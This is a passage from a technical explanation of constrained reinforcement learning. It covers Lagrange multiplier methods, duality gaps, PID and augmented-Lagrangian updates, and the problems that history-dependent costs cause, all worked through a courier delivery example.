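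| Learner | Closeness to a violation | Steps back to the start |
|---|---|---|
| RECREG, with a backup policy | Slightly unstable, worse final policy | More stable, optimal final policy |
| Q-learning with a fixed penalty | Collapsed to a safe policy with no reward | Safer and better at the task |

Shaping thus helped or harmed depending on the potential, even though both potentials use the formula for potential-based shaping. The theorem concerns which policies are optimal and doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find one. It also doesn't cover infinite potentials, and the return-distance potential is infinite after a violation because the automaton can't return from there. Goodall and Belardinelli take the collapse as a sign that small changes to the cost easily upset the balance between reward and safety when that balance depends on a penalty weight.

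## Lagrange multipliers and what they guarantee

Lagrange multiplier methods adjust the penalty weight during training to find the right value. For expected-cost constraints, such a value exists under fairly mild conditions. Much less is certain about the policy that training produces.

The courier example illustrates both points if the courier's owner relaxes the daily rule and accepts two incidents on up to 10% of days. Suppose the state now also records whether the day's first delivery had an incident. The cost is then Markovian, with a value of 1 for a second incident on the same day and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.1.

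The best courier still takes the shortcut first, and again if the first delivery had no incident. After an incident, it takes a second shortcut, called a *risky shortcut*, with some probability $q$. This policy earns $1.5 + 0.5q$ points a day and breaks the rule on a fraction $q/4$ of days. The 10% limit allows $q$ up to 0.4, which earns 1.7 points a day.

### The Lagrangian

The *Lagrangian* combines the return and the constraint into one score:

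$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \lambda\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] - B\bigr).$$

With several constraints, each one adds its own term and its own multiplier.

Solving the constrained problem is the same as finding the policy whose lowest score over all $\lambda \ge 0$ is highest. If a policy is over budget, its score falls without limit as $\lambda$ grows. If it is within budget, its score is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the return.

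Training reverses the order and minimises over $\lambda$ the highest score that any policy can reach. This is easier because, with $\lambda$ fixed, the best policy is the one that maximises the ordinary reward $r - \lambda c$. The best score at a given $\lambda$ is the *dual function*

$$d(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda).$$

No feasible policy can earn more than $d(\lambda)$, whatever $\lambda$ is, because the constraint term never lowers a feasible policy's score. For the courier, the highest score always comes from $q = 0$ or $q = 1$, so

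$$d(\lambda) = \max\bigl(1.5 + 0.1\lambda,\ 2 - 0.15\lambda\bigr).$$

This upper bound is 1.85 points at $\lambda = 1$ and 1.8 at $\lambda = 3$. It is lowest at $\lambda = 2$, where it equals the 1.7 points that the best feasible courier earns, so the duality gap is zero.

The dual function is convex because it is the maximum of straight lines in $\lambda$. Its slope at each $\lambda$ is the budget minus the expected cost of the best policy for that $\lambda$. The multiplier update changes $\lambda$ in proportion to the expected cost minus the budget, so it is gradient descent on a convex function, however complicated the policy is.

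### One cycle of training

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, describe an algorithm that repeats three steps. Here is one cycle for the courier, starting from $\lambda = 1$ with a step size $\eta$ of 1:

1. Hold $\lambda$ fixed and train the policy on the reward $r - \lambda c$. A risky shortcut earns 1 point and breaks the rule half the time, so it is worth $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The courier learns to always take the shortcut.
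2. Run the policy and measure its average cost. It breaks the rule on 25% of days.
3. Update the multiplier. The cost is 0.15 over budget, so $\lambda$ goes up to 1.15.

Fully training the policy in every cycle takes a lot of computation, so many implementations take only one or a few gradient steps on the policy before each update of the multiplier. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) also divides the whole objective by $1+\lambda$, because a large multiplier can otherwise cause excessively large changes to the policy. With a multiplier of 9, the reward then has a weight of 10% and the cost 90%.

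### When the duality gap is zero

Paternain and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero for discounted CMDPs under three conditions:

- *Bounded rewards and costs.* There is a fixed limit on the size of any single step's reward or cost.
- *A strictly feasible policy.* At least one policy stays below the budget with room to spare, a requirement known as *Slater's condition*. "Shortcut until incident" satisfies it, with a cost of 0 against a budget of 0.1.
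- *All randomised policies.* The agent may use any action probabilities in any state. If the courier could not randomise, its best feasible policy would earn 1.5, while the multiplier problem would still have a value of 1.7.

The duality gap can be zero even when Slater's condition fails. Under the original daily rule, the condition fails because the budget is 0 and no policy can have a cost below 0. With the record in the state, the dual function is then $\max(1.5,\ 2 - \lambda/4)$. Its minimum is 1.5, reached at every $\lambda \ge 2$, and the best feasible courier also earns 1.5.

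The theorem is not obvious, because expected totals are not linear in a policy's action probabilities. Suppose an agent has to step forward twice to reach a door. One policy always steps forward and another never does. An agent that averages their action probabilities steps forward half the time and reaches the door in 25% of runs. An agent that picks one of the two policies at random before each run reaches it in 50%.

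The proof therefore uses occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. For a discounted problem, the occupancy measure of a policy is

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The expected total cost is then

$$\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

and the same formula holds for the reward. Both totals are linear in $\rho$.

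Occupancy measures also form a convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is the occupancy measure of some policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows how to find a memoryless one. In each state, the probability of an action is its share of that state's total:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

In the door example, this policy takes the first step half the time. It always takes the second step, because only the agent that always steps forward gets past the first. The policy therefore reaches the door in 50% of runs.

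If one policy has a high reward and a high cost and another has a low reward and a low cost, a memoryless policy can achieve any weighted average of the two. This makes the best achievable return a concave function of the budget, so its curve lies on or below each of its tangents. The slope of the tangent at the chosen budget is the optimal multiplier, and Slater's condition ensures that the tangent isn't vertical.

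The courier can earn $1.5 + 2B$ points for a budget $B$ between 0 and 0.25. The slope is 2, so each extra percentage point of rule-breaking days adds 0.02 points.

In a small environment with known transition probabilities, a designer can solve the problem without a multiplier. Finding the best occupancy measure within the budget is a linear program, and the formula above turns the solution into a policy. For the courier, this gives $q = 0.4$. The method takes a lot of computation when there are many states and actions.

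Neural networks can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues consider networks that can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total error of $\epsilon$ in every state. The value of the multiplier problem then falls short of the true optimum by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times a factor that grows with the size of the rewards and multipliers. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ is 0.1. They add that many networks used in practice generally can't approximate every policy, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

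They tested the theory on a grid with two bridges, where the shortest route crosses an unsafe one. The agent had to avoid that bridge with 99% probability. The gap practically vanished when they solved step 1 of each cycle exactly. It shrank more slowly when they took a single gradient step instead. In both cases the agent learned to use the safe bridge. When they forced the policy to treat blocks of neighbouring squares alike, the gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent couldn't learn a successful policy.

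Their convergence theorem bounds how far $d(\lambda)$ is from the best achievable return after a given number of updates, but it doesn't bound the cost of the agent's policy at that point.

### Why the right multiplier can give the wrong policy

At the optimal multiplier, every solution of the constrained problem has the highest possible score, but other policies may have the same score. For the courier at $\lambda = 2$,

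$$L = 1.5 + 0.5q - 2\left(\frac{q}{4} - 0.1\right) = 1.7$$

for every $q$. A courier that always takes the shortcut breaks the rule on 25% of days and still scores 1.7. An algorithm that only maximises the score has no reason to prefer $q = 0.4$. This must happen in any problem whose only solutions are random, since some deterministic policy always ties for the highest score.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent monitors two sites from a base. The agent can go from the base to either site, and it can stay at a site or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and, subject to that, as much time as possible at the base. Time is measured as a long-run share, without discounting.

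The solution is to choose between the two available actions by tossing a fair coin at every step, which divides the time equally between the three places. But the designer can't obtain this policy by weighting the places. Suppose a step at the base earns 1 point and a step at each site earns that site's multiplier, which is a bonus here because the constraints are minimums.

| Multipliers | Policy with the highest score |
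|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to the base whenever possible, which takes up half the time |
| Site 1 above 1 and higher than site 2 | Stay at site 1 for ever |
| Site 2 above 1 and higher than site 1 | Stay at site 2 for ever |
| Both exactly 1 | Every policy |

The first three rows all break a constraint. When the agent spends half its time at the base, the other half isn't enough to give each site a third of the total. The last row includes the solution only because it includes everything.

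Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained a policy and its multipliers together on this problem for 400,000 runs of ten steps each. The policy never settled and, at site 1, kept switching between always staying and always leaving. Only the average over time met the requirement. The policy also reacted late. In one switch near the end of training, the multiplier for site 1 passed 1 after about 382,000 runs, but the policy changed only after about 390,000, because it first had to relearn what to do. Meanwhile the multiplier kept growing, which made the next swing larger.

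The courier behaves the same way. Suppose it trains fully in every round, with a step size of 1 and a starting multiplier of 1.92.

| Round | $\lambda$ | Value of a risky shortcut | Policy | Days that break the rule | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 0.04 | Always shortcut | 25% | 2 |
| 2 | 2.07 | −0.035 | Shortcut until incident | 0% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 0.015 | Always shortcut | 25% | 2 |
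| 4 | 2.12 | −0.06 | Shortcut until incident | 0% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.02 | −0.01 | Shortcut until incident | 0% | 1.5 |

After round 5 the multiplier is back at 1.92 and the cycle starts again. Over the five rounds, the courier breaks the rule on 10% of days and earns 1.7 points on average, which matches the theory's guarantee, but no single round has the right policy. If the designer stops after round 3, the courier breaks the rule two and a half times as often as the owner allows. Stopping after round 4 gives a courier that is safer than necessary and earns 0.2 points too little.

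One solution is to keep all five policies and pick one at random every morning. This is awkward for neural networks because averaging networks' weights doesn't average their policies, and storing every network from a long training run is impractical. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the multipliers after training and include them in the policy's state. They prove that the long-run average then meets every constraint with probability 1.

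### On average, at the end or throughout

A guarantee that a multiplier method satisfies its constraint can have three meanings:

- *Feasible on average over training*: the expected cost, averaged over all rounds, is within budget.
- *Feasible at the last iterate*: the final policy is within budget.
- *Feasible during training*: every policy that the agent runs while learning is within budget.

The courier in the table is feasible only on average over training. Its owner cares about the last iterate if it learns in a simulator, and about every round if it learns on real streets.

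Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two ways to add up violations over $K$ training runs. If $x_k$ is the expected cost of the policy in run $k$ minus the budget, the two totals are

$$\text{weak regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} x_k, \qquad \text{strong regret} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\ x_k).$$

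With weak regret, a cautious run cancels out a dangerous one. Over one cycle of the courier's table, the weak regret is $2 \times 0.15 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0$, while the strong regret is 0.3. After 1,000 cycles, the weak regret is still 0, but the strong regret is 300.

Earlier bounds for multiplier methods in unknown environments covered only weak regret. Müller and colleagues give a method whose strong regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$. The average violation per run therefore shrinks towards zero, and so does the share of runs that exceed the budget by more than any fixed amount. The method comes close to staying within the budget during training, but the bound still allows some violations and doesn't cover the last policy specifically.

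The method needs a policy known to be strictly feasible, such as driving a racing car so slowly that it never leaves the track. The agent first repeats this policy for a while to learn about the environment before looking for a better one. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions. Each update takes more computation than in an ordinary multiplier method.

### Which variable should change slowly

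The courier's swings depend partly on how fast the policy and the multiplier change relative to each other. Szepesvári shows this with a simulated problem that has one state and two actions. The agent takes action 1 with probability $x$ and must minimize $x$ subject to $x \ge 0.5$. The optimal multiplier is 1, and at that value every $x$ gives the same Lagrangian.

At update $k$, the slow variable has a step size of $1/k$ and the fast one has a step size of $1/\sqrt{k}$. After 100 updates, these are 0.01 and 0.1. When the policy is the slow variable, $x$ converges to 0.5. When the multiplier is the slow variable, the multiplier converges to 1, but $x$ keeps swinging between 0 and 1 because the multiplier changes slowly enough for the policy to go all the way to whichever extreme is currently better.

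Szepesvári notes that when papers on learning in CMDPs update the policy and the multiplier at different speeds, almost all make the multiplier the slower one, perhaps because this lets them reuse standard algorithms and simplifies the analysis. Stooke and colleagues add that a slow multiplier may let the agent run many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Making the policy slower instead led to slow convergence with oscillations in the simulation, and Szepesvári knew of no complete proof that this approach works in general.

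A multiplier can also update too quickly. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero when the policy is under budget and as large as the designer permits when it is over. A multiplier that updates very quickly therefore jumps between these extremes.

### PID control

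Stooke and colleagues borrowed a remedy from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations, an approach engineers call *integral control*. It keeps growing while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling. So the multiplier peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and it pushes the cost lower than necessary.

Their update adds a *proportional* term, which responds to the current violation, and a *derivative* term, which responds to rising costs. Together these make a PID controller:

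$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\ K_P\,x_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D \max(0,\ x_k - x_{k-1})\bigr).$$

Here $x_k$ is the measured cost minus the limit, and $I_k$ is the running total of violations, which can't go below zero. Each of the three constants sets the strength of one term.

Suppose the limit is 50 and the cost is 80 in the first round and 60 in the second. With $K_I = 0.01$ and no other terms, the multiplier rises from 0.3 to 0.4, although the cost is falling. Adding a proportional term with coefficient 0.05 makes the multiplier fall instead, from 1.8 to 0.9.

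Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move towards goals past hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, the cost oscillated or overshot its limit in most tasks. They compared methods by total violation during training, which is the same sum as strong regret. In all four tasks where they varied $K_I$, adding a proportional term reduced this sum for every $K_I$ below 0.1. At higher values, the integral term dominated.

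Without a proportional term, a larger $K_I$ also suppressed the oscillations, but it lowered the return. On a task with a four-legged robot, the multiplier swung to its extremes without proportional control but stayed fairly steady with it, and the robot could keep improving. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

A better multiplier update can't help if the policy trains to completion in every round and never randomises. The courier's policy is then either "always shortcut" or "shortcut until incident", and no sequence of multipliers will produce $q = 0.4$. PID control can work only when the policy changes gradually.

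### The augmented Lagrangian

*The augmented Lagrangian method*, which dates from 1969, removes the tie itself by adding a squared term to the score. If $x$ is the policy's expected cost minus the budget, the new score is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \frac{1}{2\kappa}\Bigl(\max(0,\ \lambda + \kappa x)^2 - \lambda^2\Bigr),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the squared term. For the courier at $\lambda = 2$ and $\kappa = 20$, this simplifies to $1.7 - 10x^2$.

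| Probability of a risky shortcut | $x$ | Lagrangian | Augmented Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.7 | 1.475 |

Now only the right policy has the highest score. A squared penalty on its own always leaves the policy slightly over its limit, but here the multiplier corrects for that.

The squared term applies to an average over runs, so it doesn't split into rewards for individual steps, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can't maximise the new score directly. A single gradient step is still easy, because it is the same as a step on the ordinary Lagrangian with a weight of $\max(0,\ \lambda + \kappa x)$ on the cost. The $\kappa x$ part is proportional to the current violation, like the proportional term in PID control.

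*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes this connection precise for proportional-integral (PI) control, which leaves out the derivative term. If a constraint requires a quantity to *equal* a target, the two methods produce the same sequence of solutions, given matching settings and starting points. For a budget, which is only an upper limit, the sequences differ, but both methods are stable at the same points under a standard technical condition.

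PI control is therefore guaranteed to converge to any well-behaved local solution if it starts close enough, the proportional term is strong enough and the steps are small enough. The ordinary multiplier lacks this guarantee.

In the courier example, if $q$ and $\lambda$ both change by very small gradient steps, the probability $q$ rises while $\lambda$ is below 2, and $\lambda$ rises while $q$ is above 0.4. The pair circles the solution without getting closer under the ordinary update, but spirals in when a proportional term is added.

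The guarantee covers only the last iterate, so earlier iterates may violate the constraints. It is also local, so it doesn't cover training that starts far from a solution. The theorems assume exact gradients, whereas reinforcement learning estimates them from a limited number of runs. The equivalence also requires exactly one gradient step on the policy per multiplier update. If the policy takes several steps, only the first matches the augmented Lagrangian method, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien then recommend using that method explicitly. Stooke and colleagues used PPO, which usually takes several steps on each batch of data, so the proof only partly explains the success of their experiments.

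A stronger proportional term damps oscillations more, and above some finite strength they disappear near the solution. But if the term is too strong, convergence slows. The right strength depends on the solution, which the designer doesn't know in advance. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest adjusting the strength during training with the schedules that already exist for $\kappa$.

### Other remedies

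An *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for randomness, can also break ties. According to Yu and colleagues, it can smooth the dual function, as long as the policy adapts fully to each multiplier. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the courier takes a risky shortcut 50% of the time at $\lambda = 2$ and about 40% of the time at $\lambda = 2.08$. A single multiplier then gives almost exactly the right policy, which earns about 1.70 points. A smaller bonus distorts the courier's other choices less, but it requires a more precise multiplier. With a weight of 0.01, raising $\lambda$ from 1.99 to 2.01 lowers the probability of taking the shortcut from 62% to 38%.

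Yu and colleagues also replace the multiplier update. Their version responds to both the average cost and the cost of the highest-scoring runs, so the multiplier can rise before the average exceeds the budget. They tested it on HASARD, a benchmark in which agents see through a first-person camera. Their method earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while keeping the average cost within budget. In four of those six, its average cost was also lower than the humans'.

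They prove that in small environments, with an entropy bonus added to the objective, the last iterate converges as long as the policy and the multiplier don't react to each other too strongly. The resulting policy may still exceed the budget or earn less reward than it could. It is guaranteed to be optimal for the objective with the bonus only if one of the method's settings is set to a value that depends on the optimal multiplier, which the designer doesn't know beforehand.

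*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. The ordinary multiplier and PID control are special cases of its update formula, and the controller reduced oscillation further in simulations.

### How sensitive multipliers are to their settings

The useful range of multipliers varies widely between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of eight fixed multipliers, from 0.3 to 1,000, in five environments. The researchers checked how high the multiplier could go while the agent still kept more than 75% of the return it earned without one.

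| Environment | Highest multiplier |
|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 |
| CarGoal | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 |
| PointGoal | 30 |
| Ant | 30 |

These values served as both the upper limit and the step size for an adaptive multiplier. On average, the multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of its limit and then declined slowly. A designer who copied the limit and step size from Ant to DarkRoom would make both 30 times too large.

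Part of the variation comes from the scale of the reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the optimal multiplier becomes 10 times as large, and a controller with unchanged settings takes much longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by continually rescaling the cost so that, at a multiplier of 1, reward and cost affect the policy equally strongly. In a navigation task with rewards at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their normal size, training differed greatly without this correction and was nearly identical with it.

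## Why the guarantee can fail when costs depend on history

Multiplier methods rely on the theorem by Paternain and colleagues that the duality gap is zero. The proof calculates a policy's expected cost from the policy's occupancy measure, which records how often it takes each action in each state. Those frequencies don't determine the expected cost when the cost is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on earlier states and actions.

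### Equal frequencies, unequal risk

Suppose one courier takes the shortcut on the first delivery and tosses a coin to choose the road for the second. Another follows the policy "shortcut until incident". On average, both take the shortcut on every first delivery and half of the second deliveries, so both earn 1.5 points a day. The state records only which delivery is next, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure.

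The coin-tossing courier breaks the daily rule when the first delivery has an incident, the coin selects the shortcut and the second delivery has an incident too. This happens on $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5\%$ of days. The other courier never breaks the rule.

A designer could attach any cost $c$ to each combination of delivery and road. Both policies would then have the expected cost

$$c(\text{1st, shortcut}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c(\text{2nd, shortcut}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,c(\text{2nd, main road}).$$

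No choice of $c$ makes this 12.5% for one policy and 0% for the other.

Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that, under mild conditions, every history-dependent policy has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. The counterpart earns the same expected return, but its trajectories can be quite different. In their example, an agent can continue or stop. Suppose a policy continues exactly nine times and then stops, so every run takes ten steps. A counterpart that has to use the same probabilities at every step stops with probability 1/10 each time. It also continues nine times on average, but 35% of its runs take more than ten steps.

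They also prove that the counterpart can produce every trajectory that the original policy can. The counterpart therefore sometimes breaks any rule that the original sometimes breaks, and it may also break rules that the original never does.

The zero-gap proof splits the expected total cost into one term per time step and relies on each term depending only on the probabilities of the states and actions at that step. This holds for a Markovian cost. With a history-dependent cost, the proof fails because each term also depends on which earlier events those actions tend to follow, and the occupancy measure leaves this out.

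A weighted average of two occupancy measures still belongs to some memoryless policy, but that policy's cost may no longer be the weighted average of the two costs. For example, suppose one courier uses the shortcut only on the first delivery and another uses it only on the second, so neither ever breaks the daily rule. Averaging their occupancy measures equally gives a memoryless policy that takes the shortcut half the time on each delivery and breaks the rule on 6.25% of days. As *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* points out, the set of policies that satisfy a chance constraint is generally non-convex.

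Without this property, the guarantee no longer holds, but there isn't always a gap. If a memoryless courier is allowed to break the daily rule on 10% of days, its best policy is to take the shortcut on every first delivery and on 40% of second deliveries, which earns 1.4 points. The multiplier problem over memoryless policies also has a value of 1.4, at $\lambda = 4$.

### A day permit creates a gap

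In a variant of this example, only the rule changes. Incidents no longer matter, but the courier needs a permit for each day on which it uses the shortcut, and it has permits for half the days. The cost is 1 for a day with at least one shortcut and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.5. This cost depends on history because using the shortcut on the second delivery requires another permit only if the courier didn't use it on the first.

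A memoryless courier that takes the shortcut with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ needs a permit on a fraction $1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ of days. It earns the most within the budget when the two probabilities are equal, so

$$(1-p)^2 = 0.5, \qquad p = 1 - \sqrt{0.5} = 0.293.$$

This courier earns $2 \times 0.293 = 0.586$ points a day.

In the multiplier problem, the courier's score is

$$p_1 + p_2 - \lambda\bigl(1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2) - 0.5\bigr).$$

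If either probability is fixed, the score is a straight line in the other, so some policy that never randomises has the highest score. Taking one shortcut is never best, since a second one adds a point without needing another permit. That leaves "never shortcut" and "always shortcut":

$$d(\lambda) = \max\bigl(0.5\lambda,\ 2 - 0.5\lambda\bigr).$$

The minimum is 1, at $\lambda = 2$. The multiplier problem therefore has a value of 1 point a day, but the best memoryless courier earns 0.586, so the duality gap is 0.414.

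When the gap is zero, the right policy at least ties for the highest score at the optimal multiplier. Here the best memoryless policy scores 0.586 at $\lambda = 2$, while "always shortcut" and "never shortcut" both score 1. The best memoryless policy doesn't have the highest score at any other multiplier either, so a learner that fully maximises the score in each round will never choose it. An augmented Lagrangian with a strong enough squared term could hold the courier at $p = 0.293$, but the courier would still earn only 0.586.

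The gap in the peak-cost example of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues disappeared once the action probabilities could change over time. The same change doesn't close the gap in the permit example, because the courier can already use a different probability for each delivery.

### How a remembered coin toss closes it

Suppose the courier tosses one coin each morning, takes the shortcut on both deliveries if it lands heads, and takes the main road on both if it lands tails.

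| Policy | Points per day | Days that need a permit |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut with probability 0.293 on each delivery | 0.586 | 50% |
| A new coin toss for each delivery | 1 | 75% |
| One coin toss each morning | 1 | 50% |

The single coin toss earns 1 point, which equals the value of the multiplier problem, so the gap is zero. No policy can do better, since a day with a permit earns at most 2 points and only half the days have one. The courier doesn't have to remember how the coin landed, because it can look at which road it took first and take the same road again.

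The bottom two policies in the table have the same occupancy measure. The one that uses a single coin toss needs fewer permits because it takes both shortcuts on the same days.

The same method can mix any two policies. If an agent picks $\pi_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise $\pi_2$, and follows its choice for the whole run, then for any quantity $f$ that depends on the trajectory,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}[f(\tau)] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1}[f(\tau)] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_2}[f(\tau)].$$

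This holds no matter how $f$ depends on history. The agent can therefore achieve any weighted average of the two policies' returns and costs, so the best return is again a concave function of the budget. If some policy is strictly feasible, the usual proof of zero duality gap then works.

Memory also lets the courier react to incidents, so under the daily rule the policy "shortcut until incident" earns more than any mixture of memoryless policies that never breaks the rule.

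*A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) proves that the duality gap is zero for policies that can use everything an agent has observed and done. The theorem assumes discounting, finitely many actions, countably many possible observations and suitable bounds on rewards and costs. The underlying state can be of any kind, so it can contain a record of the run, even one the agent doesn't observe directly. The theorem therefore covers costs that depend on history. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) uses the same result to build a multiplier method that works with compressed histories.

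Khan and Subramanian state the theorem for teams whose members randomise independently, but the day permit provides a counterexample. Suppose two couriers share a permit, make one delivery each at the same time, and each toss their own coin. They have the same options as the memoryless courier, and the same gap of 0.414. A single agent with full memory avoids this problem because it can use one coin toss for the whole run. To do the same, a team would need a coin toss that all its members can see.

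If the policy has to stay memoryless, the gap may still be small. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, consider runs with time steps 0 to $T$ that must stay within a safe set throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$. They prove that the gap is at most

$$\hat\lambda\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the optimal multiplier for a stricter limit on the average share of unsafe steps. The same argument works for the permit if each shortcut counts as an unsafe step. With $\hat\lambda = 2$, $\delta = 0.5$ and two steps, it gives a bound of 0.5, compared with the actual gap of 0.414. Lowering $\delta$ tightens the bound only if $\hat\lambda$ doesn't grow too much in response.

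### When no violations are allowed

Slater's condition fails when the budget is zero and costs are never negative, as under the courier's daily rule. Khan and Subramanian use the condition only to prove that some finite multiplier reaches the optimum, not to prove that the gap is zero.

In a problem with finitely many states, actions and time steps, a finite multiplier exists anyway. Write $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ for a policy's expected return and cost, and $R^*$ for the best return without violations. A multiplier is large enough if

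$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_\pi - R^*}{C_\pi}$$

for every deterministic policy that sometimes violates the rule. There are only finitely many of these policies, even if they can use history, so one of the ratios is the largest. For a courier that remembers incidents, the largest ratio under the daily rule is $0.5/0.25 = 2$, which comes from always taking the shortcut.

With infinitely many choices, there may be no largest ratio of extra reward to added risk. Suppose a lorry driver can exceed the safe speed by any amount $x$ between 0 and 1, which earns $x$ points but overturns the lorry with probability $x^2$. If the driver may never risk overturning, the only feasible choice is $x = 0$. With a multiplier, the driver maximises $x - \lambda x^2$, and for $\lambda \ge 0.5$ the best choice is $x = 1/(2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 100$, the driver still speeds slightly and overturns on 0.0025% of trips.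 The maximum value of the multiplier problem, $1/(4\lambda)$, approaches zero as $\lambda$ grows, so there is no duality gap, but no finite multiplier makes $x = 0$ the best choice.

A multiplier with a zero budget never falls during training, because the expected cost is never below the budget. For this courier, the multiplier stops rising once it is above 2 and the courier has learned the right policy, but for the lorry it would keep rising forever.

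Guarantees that rely on strict feasibility also weaken as the margin below the budget shrinks. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy stays below the budget by a margin $\xi$, the optimal multiplier is at most $2/(\xi(1-\gamma))$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 200 for a margin of 0.1 and 20,000 for a margin of 0.001. The multiplier a problem needs may be much smaller, as it is for the courier.

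### Errors in learned cost estimates

Even if the right policy exists, the learning algorithm may estimate its costs incorrectly. Many algorithms, including Q-learning, use *one-step* estimates, which add an action's immediate cost to the current estimate of future costs from the next state. This works if the next state contains everything that affects later costs.

Suppose the courier takes the shortcut on half of its first deliveries and on all of its second deliveries. It then breaks the daily rule on 12.5% of days. Its state on the second delivery doesn't record what happened on the first, so a one-step method estimates the same 12.5% chance of breaking the rule from that state, whichever road the courier took first.

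| Road on first delivery | Actual chance of breaking the rule | One-step estimate | Average over whole days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Main road | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |

The one-step method therefore gives no safety reason to avoid the shortcut on the first delivery. Averaging over whole days gives the correct answer for that choice. But on the second delivery, both methods estimate a 12.5% risk for the shortcut, although the actual risk is 50% after an incident and zero otherwise. The estimate also depends on the policy, and rises to 25% if the courier starts taking the shortcut on every first delivery.

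Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, illustrate the problem with a T-shaped maze. The colour of the first square shows which way to turn at the junction, but the agent can't see it from there. A one-step method in effect models the junction as a place where either turn succeeds half the time. Allen and colleagues propose comparing one-step estimates with averages over whole runs. They prove that the two agree in every MDP and almost always differ in a broad class of problems with hidden information, so a designer can treat a difference as a sign that the state is missing information.

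A value estimate can converge and still be wrong. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026), one-step value estimation and Q-learning can converge on non-Markovian data under suitable conditions. But they converge to the answer for an artificial Markov model that matches the data's long-run behaviour, and that answer may differ from the one for the real process.

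Policy-gradient methods can avoid this bias by using whole trajectories. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, prove that one trajectory gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient even if rewards depend on the entire history. For a cost and a policy with parameters $\theta$, the estimate has the form

$$\hat g = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\Bigl(\sum_{k=t}^{H} c_k\Bigr)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \cdot),$$

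where the dot stands for the information that the policy uses. Each action's term is weighted by the cost that actually followed it, so the method doesn't need an estimate of future cost for each state.

These estimates can be very noisy when violations are rare. Suppose the courier always takes the shortcut first and takes it again with probability $p_2 = 0.1$. It breaks the rule on a fraction $p_2/4$ of days (2.5%), so the true gradient with respect to $p_2$ is 0.25. The estimate from one day is 10 if the courier breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Its average is correct, but its standard deviation is 1.56. The courier needs about 3,900 days of data to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient. With $p_2 = 0.01$, it needs about 39,900 days.

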